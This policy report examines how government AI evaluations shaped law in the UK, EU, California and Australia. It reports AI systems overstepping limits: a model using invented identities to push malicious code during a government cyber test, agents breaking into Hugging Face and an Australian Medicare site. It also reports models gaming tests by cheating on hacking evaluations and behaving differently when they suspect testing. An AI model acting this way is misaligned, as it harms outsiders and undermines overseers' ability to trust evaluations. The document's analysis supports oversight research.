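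The results on loss of control are harder to use. AISI tested models on simplified versions of the tasks needed to copy themselves across the internet, such as buying computing power and passing the identity checks that banks require. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The models were better at obtaining money and computers than at installing a copy and keeping it running. AISI also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that a model had underperformed on purpose. It found none, but acknowledged that its monitor could have missed them. A parliament could take these results as a reason to require developers to have a shutdown plan, but the tests don't measure how likely a model is to try to copy itself outside a laboratory.

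### Persuasion

AISI's largest published experiments concern politics. In December 2025 the journal *Science* published its study of persuasion, in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models. The researchers measured people's opinions before and after each conversation and compared the change with a control group's. Larger models were more persuasive, but training a model specifically to persuade made more difference than size. Some small open-source models trained this way rivalled much larger commercial ones. The methods that made models more persuasive, such as telling them to pack their answers with facts, also tended to make their claims less accurate.

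A law on political chatbots would therefore miss some of the most persuasive ones if it covered only the largest models, as laws on frontier AI often do. The study is less useful for deciding whether such a law is necessary, because a change of opinion in an experiment may not last until an election, and voters usually choose whether to talk to a chatbot at all.

In a separate, more reassuring AISI experiment, people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as those who used an internet search, and both groups came to believe less misinformation. AISI noted that other studies had found larger effects on belief in misinformation. In its survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32 per cent of chatbot users had asked one about the 2024 general election in the week before the vote, equivalent to 13 per cent of eligible voters.

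### Hacking tests in 2026

AISI uses two main kinds of hacking test. In a capture-the-flag task, a model has to find a weakness in a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. In a cyber range, it has to carry out a long attack on a simulated computer network without help. When the Trends Report appeared, the best models solved about half of the tasks suited to someone in the first years of a security career, up from less than 9 per cent in late 2023. They still did badly on the ranges.

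That changed in April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the Anthropic model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company that would take a human about 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview.

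| Published | Model | Range | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
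| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 11 to 60 per cent, and six with a rate of about 31 to 83 per cent, so the improvement on The Last Ones could be luck. But a single success is enough to prove that a model can do a task, and the newer version also solved Cooling Tower, where the older one had got stuck.

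AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A setup error had given the model a head start, and no security team was watching the network.

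These results help legislators decide whether to make developers restrict access to their most capable models and whether to impose stricter security duties on the operators of hospitals or power grids, but the size of the danger remains uncertain. AISI wrote that its April ranges had no active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so it could not say whether Mythos Preview would get into a well-defended network. AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the models' cyber safeguards off, so finding out what the public can do with GPT-6.2 Astra would require a separate test of those safeguards.

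The first practical advice was for organisations, not lawmakers. After the Mythos test, AISI recommended regular security updates, tighter control over who can log in, and better records of network activity. After Zero Energy, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Agencies can publish such advice on the same day as a test result, and it is useful whatever the exact size of the risk, but organisations don't have to follow it.

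### How far open-weight models trail

Anyone can download and change an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A developer can withdraw a closed model or ban a customer who abuses it, but it permanently loses both options once people have copies of an open-weight model. When a dangerous ability appears in a closed model, defenders and legislators therefore have until it appears in an open-weight one to prepare.

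AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025. AISI matched each open-weight model with the closed model whose scores were most similar, then counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On the cyber ranges it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, but AISI gave those results less weight because it had so few ranges.

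Safeguards did little to hinder the testers. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model in the study, sometimes refused a task, they asked again. A long attempt on one range cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with either Claude model, although DeepSeek did not get as far.

These figures help in deciding whether a law on frontier models should impose its duties before an open release, since little can be regulated afterwards. They also indicate roughly how long a rule for closed models alone would keep a capability from becoming widely available. They can't show whether restricting open models would be worth losing their benefits, which AISI says include privacy, lower cost and independent research. Both open-weight models in the study came from Chinese developers, so a British or American law could restrict their use at home but would have little power over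 their release.

The estimate may not hold for later models, and AISI warned that it did not predict whether open models would match the sudden jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI and CAISI then jointly tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models at hacking.

### The test that reached real people

In July 2026 AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. The models had access to the open internet so they could download tools, and AISI had turned off the developers' filters against misuse. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped the runs within about an hour.

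AISI's *Incident Report*, which came out a week later, listed 19 actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

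AISI accepted part of the responsibility. Errors in the instructions for some runs had led the model to conclude that it could not solve the task legitimately, and nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". But in some runs the model had everything it needed to solve the task legitimately and still went outside the task.

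In October, AISI (2026) published a further investigation on the same day as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The main question was whether the model had known that the people were real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the events in simulation. Mythos 5 often wrote in its reasoning that its targets were part of the test, and gave bad reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems to a lesser degree.

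The two organisations disagreed about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). One explanation is better training, and the other is that newer models more often recognise when they are being tested. If the second is right, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. The usefulness of a law requiring models to pass a behavioural test before release would therefore depend on which explanation is right.

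The incident also bears on whether the law should require developers and evaluators to report serious events, as AISI did here by choice, and on how securely they should have to run dangerous tests. It cannot settle who should pay when a company's model injures an outsider during a government experiment. It also does not show how often such events happen in ordinary use, since AISI stressed that it had seen only a few, under unusual conditions.

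### How much weight the results can bear

Some errors in these tests make models look weaker than they are. AISI often lacked the access to fine-tune models, and it did not always build the best software tools around them or let them run for as long as a determined attacker would. The length of a run matters a great deal. For its main measure of progress in hacking, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. On the ranges it allowed 100 million, and the best models were still improving when they reached that limit. AISI says the lower limit makes results comparable from year to year. Without it, models now succeed so often that the measure can no longer track progress.

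Other errors make models look more dangerous than they are. A practice network without defenders is easier to attack than a bank's network. *When AI leaves the lab*, a paper by British officials working on government cyber defence, says that tests in artificial environments give "a limited understanding of real-world use". Models also cheat on tests, and in July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Somebody therefore has to read a test's records before trusting its score.

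Lawmakers can rely most on findings that something is possible, such as a complete attack on a simulated network or a successful jailbreak. More testing will not overturn these findings, though it may show that they matter less in practice. A finding that a model failed to do something is much weaker evidence, though developers would want to use it as proof of safety. Tests of whether a model will misbehave, rather than whether it can, provide weaker evidence still. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* called them "still nascent" in November 2025.

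Outsiders can check only some of these findings because AISI withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks and some of its methods, citing the risk of misuse. That risk is a good reason to hide instructions for handling a virus, but a less convincing one for not naming the company whose safeguards failed in 10 minutes. Developers might share less, though, if AISI published such things. AISI says developers keep working with it because its evaluations are rigorous and reproducible. Anthropic nevertheless released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*).

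Results also go out of date quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete, measured by how long a human expert would take, was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether the pace had changed for good, partly because it had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solved nearly all of them. It has responded by building harder tests and emphasising that the direction of change is the same whichever method it uses.

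The trend in test results is enough to persuade a legislature that hacking by AI deserves attention, but a statute needs a more exact boundary. If a law passed in March 2026 had covered any model that could complete the cyber range The Last Ones, it would have applied to no known model at the time. By May it would have applied to two, and by December two other models had solved a much harder range. Legislators could let a regulator choose and replace the test, but officials would then decide which models the law covers.

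## 2024 to 2026: The European Union, California and Australia

The European Union set a legal threshold for frontier models before its own officials had tested one. The threshold, in the AI Act that became law in 2024, is based on the amount of computation used to train a model, which a developer can work out without testing what the model can do. California's governor vetoed a bill with a similar threshold the same year, asking for better evidence, and signed another bill in 2025. Australia dropped its planned rules in 2025 in favour of a testing institute, then announced new ones in 2026 after an AI agent broke into a government website. Government test results had little to do with any of these decisions, though the two laws that passed require developers to disclose information that governments previously had to ask for.

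### The EU's computing threshold

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the draft had no rules for general-purpose models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, these models soon became one of the main subjects of the negotiations. France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct for them, but in December 2023 the negotiators agreed on binding rules. The European Parliament approved the text in March 2024, and the Act entered into force on 1 August.

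The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those "with systemic risk". These are models with "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps.

Developers can estimate this number in advance. Training a typical language model takes about six operations for each parameter and each token of training text, so the total is roughly

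6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens).

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which works out to about 3 × 10²³ operations, or a thirtieth of the threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or nearly four times the threshold.

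A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also put a smaller model in the class based on factors such as its benchmark scores and number of users, and it can change the threshold without a new act of parliament. Test results can therefore put a model in the class, but models ordinarily enter it because of the amount of computation used to train them.

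Government testing cannot have produced the threshold, because negotiators settled on 10²⁵ in December 2023, before AISI had published any results and before the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, existed. The threshold was a way to cover the best models of 2023 without naming them. The Commission said at the time that it would cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

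### Evaluation duties and the code of practice

Companies with models in this class must evaluate them using up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act does not specify which tests to run or what result would be unacceptable.

Much of the missing detail is in a code of practice that independent experts wrote at the Commission's invitation, with comments from about a thousand participants. Yoshua Bengio led one of the working groups. The final version, of July 2025, lists four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Before releasing a model, a company must set its own limit for how much of each risk is acceptable, test the model and send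 the AI Office a report. It must usually also bring in independent evaluators.

The code is voluntary, but following it is the easiest way to show compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The four risks closely resemble the subjects AISI had been testing, and the code recommends several of the same methods, such as red-teaming and uplift studies. This may be conceptual use, in which the work of evaluation bodies shaped what European experts thought an evaluation should include. But leading developers had already published safety policies covering weapons and hacking, and the same small community of researchers advised both companies and governments. The overlap is too general to show that the code's drafters relied on any one source.

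The Commission also published guidelines in July 2025 on which companies the rules cover. The guidelines drew on technical work by the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, about when a model counts as general-purpose, how to recognise high-impact capabilities, and when changing a model creates a new one. To decide when a changed model is new, researchers working for the JRC explored testing the original and altered models on a range of tasks to see how far their behaviour differs. The guidelines use a simpler rule. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it as a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For Llama 3.1, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs.

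The guidelines acknowledge that the amount of computing used to train a model is an imperfect proxy for what the model can do. However, a company knows this amount before it starts training, whereas it could run a behavioural test only afterwards. Research inside the Commission therefore reached the officials who wrote the guidelines, but they did not replace computing with test results. The guidelines do not bind companies, although the Commission follows them when it enforces the Act.

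### What the AI Office can do

The duties took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. According to the American law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the AI Office has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order companies to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also have a model withdrawn from the market.

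In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases in which discussions are not enough. The AI Office had already been receiving information from developers through such discussions for a year.

The EU AI Office's small staff may leave it little choice. Its unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. AISI, which has no law to enforce, has more than 100 technical staff. Pour Demain, a European think tank, recommends that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The office can also hire outside help. In 2025,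 a year after the EU passed the law that would use the tests, it offered contractors about €9 million to develop them.

A package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the package also bans, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent. In January 2026 the Commission had opened an investigation into X after such images, made with its chatbot Grok, spread on the platform. That scandal is more likely to have led to the ban than any government evaluation.

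### Waiting for Mythos

The negotiations over Mythos tested whether a government can use a statute to get access to a model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, mostly large technology companies and banks, through a programme called Project Glasswing. AISI tested the model that month by agreement with the company. The EU, which had a law on such models, was still asking for access in May.

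By then the Commission had met Anthropic "four or five" times, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Anthropic had given the Commission "extensive information", the Miami Herald reported, but not the model. OpenAI meanwhile offered the EU access to its own new model. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that once the AI Office had its enforcement powers, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access", IAPP reported.

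At the end of May Anthropic agreed to let the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, join Project Glasswing. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that ENISA was the first EU body to get such an offer. The two sides then had to work out how ENISA could use the model securely, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. An American export ban was also an obstacle. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the offer "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

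In September ENISA got access to a later version, Mythos 5. This was three months after the first selected partners received it, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). ENISA was already testing the model on 10 September, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

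Anthropic gave ENISA access to the model five weeks after the AI Office gained its powers. But it had offered access two months before those powers began, and ENISA does not enforce the AI Act, so the timing is weak evidence that the law worked. Regnier's warning, OpenAI's more generous example, and Anthropic's interest in having European agencies fix their software before criminals attacked it may each have contributed to the offer. The Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, so a company that withholds a model from most European customers can at least argue that the AI Office has no right to it.

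Britain's AISI got Mythos Preview quickly because Anthropic was willing to provide it, but in September AISI lost access to new American models for 17 days when the White House objected. Britain's experience therefore does not show that voluntary access is better. A European statute cannot override an American export ban either, but it gives the Commission a way to respond when a company refuses access.

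The Commission made its first known use of the new powers in October, when it requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in the summer in which their agents had hacked outside organisations, including the AI platform Hugging Face. The AI Office considered the documents that the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny that retells reporting by Euronews. The Act exempts research and testing that take place before a model goes on the market, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether it covers models that escape during testing.

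### California's veto and the call for evidence

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener covering AI models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and cost more than $100 million. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

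Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. He also refused to accept a law without an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", a study of how the technology was actually developing.

The message mentioned that the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, was preparing guidance on national security risks. The institute published its first evaluation of a model seven weeks later, so Newsom was citing its existence and plans, not any findings. This resembles what Weiss called the tactical use of research. It is less clear that Newsom was stalling, since he asked three academics to do the analysis and later signed a law that followed some of their advice.

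Those academics were the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Their group published a draft in March 2025 and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June. The group did not test any models. The report counted history and simulations as evidence, as well as experiments, and drew lessons from tobacco and energy companies, which had known more about the dangers of their products than they told the public. It proposed a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies manage their own risks but have to show the public and the government what they are doing.

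The group thought the evidence of danger had grown between its draft and its final report, citing the companies' own accounts of how quickly their models were improving in areas such as biological weapons. Its recommendations do not depend on any measurement by AISI or CAISI. Newsom had asked for an empirical study of AI, but the group mainly argued for how to get one.

### From the expert report to SB 53

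Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, exactly a year after vetoing the first. The law covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". A California State Assembly analysis defines this as a risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

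Most of the report's main recommendations have a counterpart in the law, but so do several parts of the vetoed bill.

| Report's recommendation | Clause in SB 53 | Clause in SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies disclose their safety practices | Published framework, and a report on each new model | Published safety plan |
| Companies report incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
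| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Outside evaluation of models | None required; developers say whether they used it | Yearly audits |
| Legal protection for independent researchers who test models | None | None |
| Thresholds that officials can keep up to date | Department of Technology recommends changes each year | State board could change them |

The strongest evidence of the report's influence is in the law's opening findings, where legislators explain their reasons. *California SB 53* (2025) repeats several of the report's principles almost word for word, for example that good evidence lets lawmakers protect consumers while drawing on companies' expertise and rewarding the best safety work. Another finding reads: "Whistleblower protections and public-facing information sharing are key instruments to increase transparency." The report's version also lists third-party evaluations.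 The legislature also dropped a requirement in an earlier draft of SB 53 for audits starting in 2030.

The borrowed wording passes the checks for citation and content. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* (2025) also says that the law codifies elements of the report. The timing is stronger evidence of direct use for the disclosure and incident rules, which Wiener added in July 2025 after the final report, than for the whistleblower protections, which were already in his bill before the group published its draft.

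SB 53's rules may instead have come from SB 1047, which had contained versions of them, so the report cannot have given Wiener the idea of making companies publish their safety plans. It did give Newsom a respectable reason to accept a milder bill. His stated objection to SB 1047, that it covered only the largest models, applies equally to SB 53. But SB 53 placed a lighter burden on developers, who no longer faced compulsory audits, a shutdown requirement or a ban on releasing dangerous models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise finds that across the United States the heaviest bills on frontier models have failed and more moderate ones have become law.

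California drew directly on expert advice for SB 53, but not on government evaluations of models. The law shows no comparable influence from AISI or CAISI. It contains no test scores, and its thresholds are based on computing power, revenue, deaths and monetary damage.

### What the disclosures have yielded

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, had described it as a model for rules that generate evidence. According to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly (2025), SB 53's disclosure rules only require developers to say "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. The law sets no standard for these explanations, so a developer with a weak testing programme can comply by describing it accurately.

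Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California had no systematic way to check what companies wrote, and that officials would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group quoted Newsom's own verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough". Its paper was part of the debate over federal bills that would override state laws.

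In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a long study of SB 53 with Scott Singer as lead writer. It is mainly a guide to putting such laws into practice, and its case for SB 53 rests more on what lawmakers could learn from the disclosures than on what they have learned so far. It credits the law with inspiring similar ones in New York and Illinois. It also says that California will have to strengthen its capacity for evaluating models and make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents. The study notes that risks that were hypothetical a year earlier are now documented, such as models breaking into outside databases. Much of the public evidence on that subject came from company announcements and outside investigators.

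Some of the people judging the law also helped to design it or now work for companies that it regulates. Cuéllar, who helped to lead the 2025 report, co-wrote the study and has since joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group now works for OpenAI. These ties do not make the study's recommendations wrong, and those recommendations include more checks on companies.

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first summary of incident reports until 2027. The Department of Technology must begin recommending changes to the law's definitions that same year, and its advice will be the first formal opportunity to use evidence gathered under the law to change it.

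### Australia drops its guardrails

In September 2024 Ed Husic, then Australia's industry minister, proposed ten "mandatory guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings and for advanced general-purpose models. One would have required companies to test their systems before release and monitor them afterwards. The government had consulted the public and experts for two and a half years and heard that existing laws were inadequate, according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decisions.

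The guardrails never became law. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing them until reviews had shown where existing law fell short. The National AI Plan, released on 2 December, confirmed that the government would not introduce them. In *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called this a "major reversal".

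The plan's chapter on safety, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, does not mention them. It says that "established laws", including those on consumer protection, online safety and privacy, "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI. A new AI Safety Institute is to test models and advise ministers and regulators on whether those laws keep pace, and regulators are to report gaps to the institute. The chapter says the government "will not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proves necessary.

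The plan makes the learn-then-regulate argument and, like Sunak's version, does not say what finding would make the government intervene. The institute received A$29.9 million and was to open in early 2026, according to the Australian Government. It did not exist when ministers decided that current law was sufficient, so its tests cannot have informed that decision. The more likely causes are the Productivity Commission's advice, the government's wish to attract investment, and the departure of Husic, who lost his post after the May 2025 election.

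By July 2026 the institute had begun to test frontier models. It had also finished a project on the risks of several AI agents working together, according to the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*. Australia's AI Safety Institute reports that it has agreements with frontier developers and that Australia has taken part in international testing exercises. These examined how models behave in different languages and whether agents leak data or help with fraud. The July statement also promised a legal "duty of care" for digital companies, new privacy rules and a review of consumer law. It presents these as separate work by individual ministers and does not link any of them to a test. By early December, the institute's evaluations had not led to any binding rule.

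### The Medicare break-in

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI explained in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed Australian government sites without permission during internal training and evaluation. It did not tell the government until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

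Albanese ordered a rapid review. Australia's AI Safety Institute helped carry it out, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that OpenAI had reported the incident too slowly and in the wrong way. It concluded that the government's procedures, which assumed a malicious attacker, did not suit an event like this. "Incidents of this nature were warnings months ago and are a reality now," the department wrote. One of the review's 18 recommendations was that the government consider making companies report AI safety incidents, including "misaligned behaviour" by their models, within a set time.

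On 10 November the government accepted all 18 and also announced plans for a new AI safety regulator, which could penalise companies for breaching security duties, failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly or refusing independent checks of their models. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reported that developers would also have to assess risks and publish their safety frameworks. Ministers were considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm.

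None of the recommendations is law yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that they set no reporting rule or start date. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people who could test the models.

The break-in can explain only part of the change of policy. According to Information Age, Albanese had already announced in July that a new Office of AI would draft national standards, with a bill expected in early 2027. The government did not yet know about the break-in, and Albanese spoke mostly of sovereignty, jobs and confidence in AI. As with the Chatsworth train collision, politicians had started on a law before they learned of the accident. The break-in seems to have affected the law's content more than Chatsworth did, since incident reporting and independent checks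 directly address what went wrong in June.

The institute's test results fail the check for content because the announced duties would make just as much sense if it had never tested a model. Its staff may have influenced the review through their general knowledge of how agents behave, which would be conceptual use. If parliament passes the bill, the law will give Australia's evaluation body a formal role, but most of the evaluations will take place after the law is passed.

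### Legislating before the evidence is in

The best argument for legislating first, made by Casper and colleagues, is that a law can compel companies to supply the evidence. Since August 2025 developers have had to tell the Commission when they are training a model above the threshold, whereas AISI learns of a new model only if the company chooses to disclose it. A commentary by Brookings, another American think tank, makes the same case for SB 53. Australia had not legislated first, and it waited three months to learn that an American company's software had entered one of its websites.

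Lawmakers do not necessarily see the evidence that a law requires companies to provide. Companies send their model reports to the AI Office, which must protect trade secrets, so members of the European Parliament see little of them. California's frameworks are public, but the companies write them and nobody is required to check them. The AI Office is better placed to verify companies' claims, if it can hire enough staff.

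The main argument against acting early is that technical thresholds become outdated quickly. The Californian threshold is ten times higher than the European one. If the computing used to train the largest models grows fourfold each year, roughly its pace in the early 2020s, the leading models will go from the European threshold to the Californian one in about 20 months. A threshold meant to single out a few exceptional models soon includes many ordinary ones. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations.

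Developers also learn to get the same performance from less computing. If the amount they need falls by a factor of three each year, matching a model that required 10²⁵ operations in December 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ three years later, far below the threshold. Newsom was right that small models could be dangerous, but the law he eventually signed did not address them.

Both legislatures foresaw part of this problem. The Commission can change its threshold or add individual models to the list, and Californian officials will recommend updates every year. Test results would be a natural basis for these decisions, which are where government testing could most clearly affect either law. But someone must still decide to use these options, and the learn-then-regulate argument also depends on someone deciding to act. The Parliament Magazine reported that, as of May 2026, the Commission had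 not yet used its power to designate a model.

Drafters can also misjudge which events matter. SB 53's reporting rules cover events such as injuries from a loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The EU's definition of a serious incident centres on death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. An agent that enters a government statistics site during training and harms nobody probably falls outside both. The Australian review, written after such an incident, recommended considering a wider duty that would cover misaligned behaviour itself.

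## 2025: The DeepSeek evaluation and the federal ban

In December 2025 the US Congress banned the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, from the Defense Department's systems, and DeepSeek's app from those of the intelligence agencies. Eleven weeks earlier, CAISI had published government test results that were very unfavourable to DeepSeek. It is unclear whether the tests led to the bans, because members of Congress had been proposing DeepSeek bans since February, and the bans that passed depend on who made a model, regardless of its test results.

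### What CAISI tested

DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight model that performed well and had cost little to train. People can use DeepSeek's models through its app, which sends whatever they type to servers in China, or download the weights and run them on their own computers. In July, President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results.

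NIST published the DeepSeek results on 30 September in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its revision R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), some of them public and others that CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so the results do not describe DeepSeek's app.

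Thirteen of the benchmarks measured performance. These scores show that the American lead was small in general knowledge and large in hacking. CAISI republished them in December to compare them with a newer Chinese model's.

| Benchmark | Subject | Best US model | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Many academic subjects | 90.2% | 85.5% | 89.0% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 86.9% | 71.2% | 79.3% |
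| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software | 66.7% | 42.6% | 54.8% |
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting software flaws | 66.7% | 42.2% | 36.7% |
| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 73.5% | 49.5% | 40.0% |

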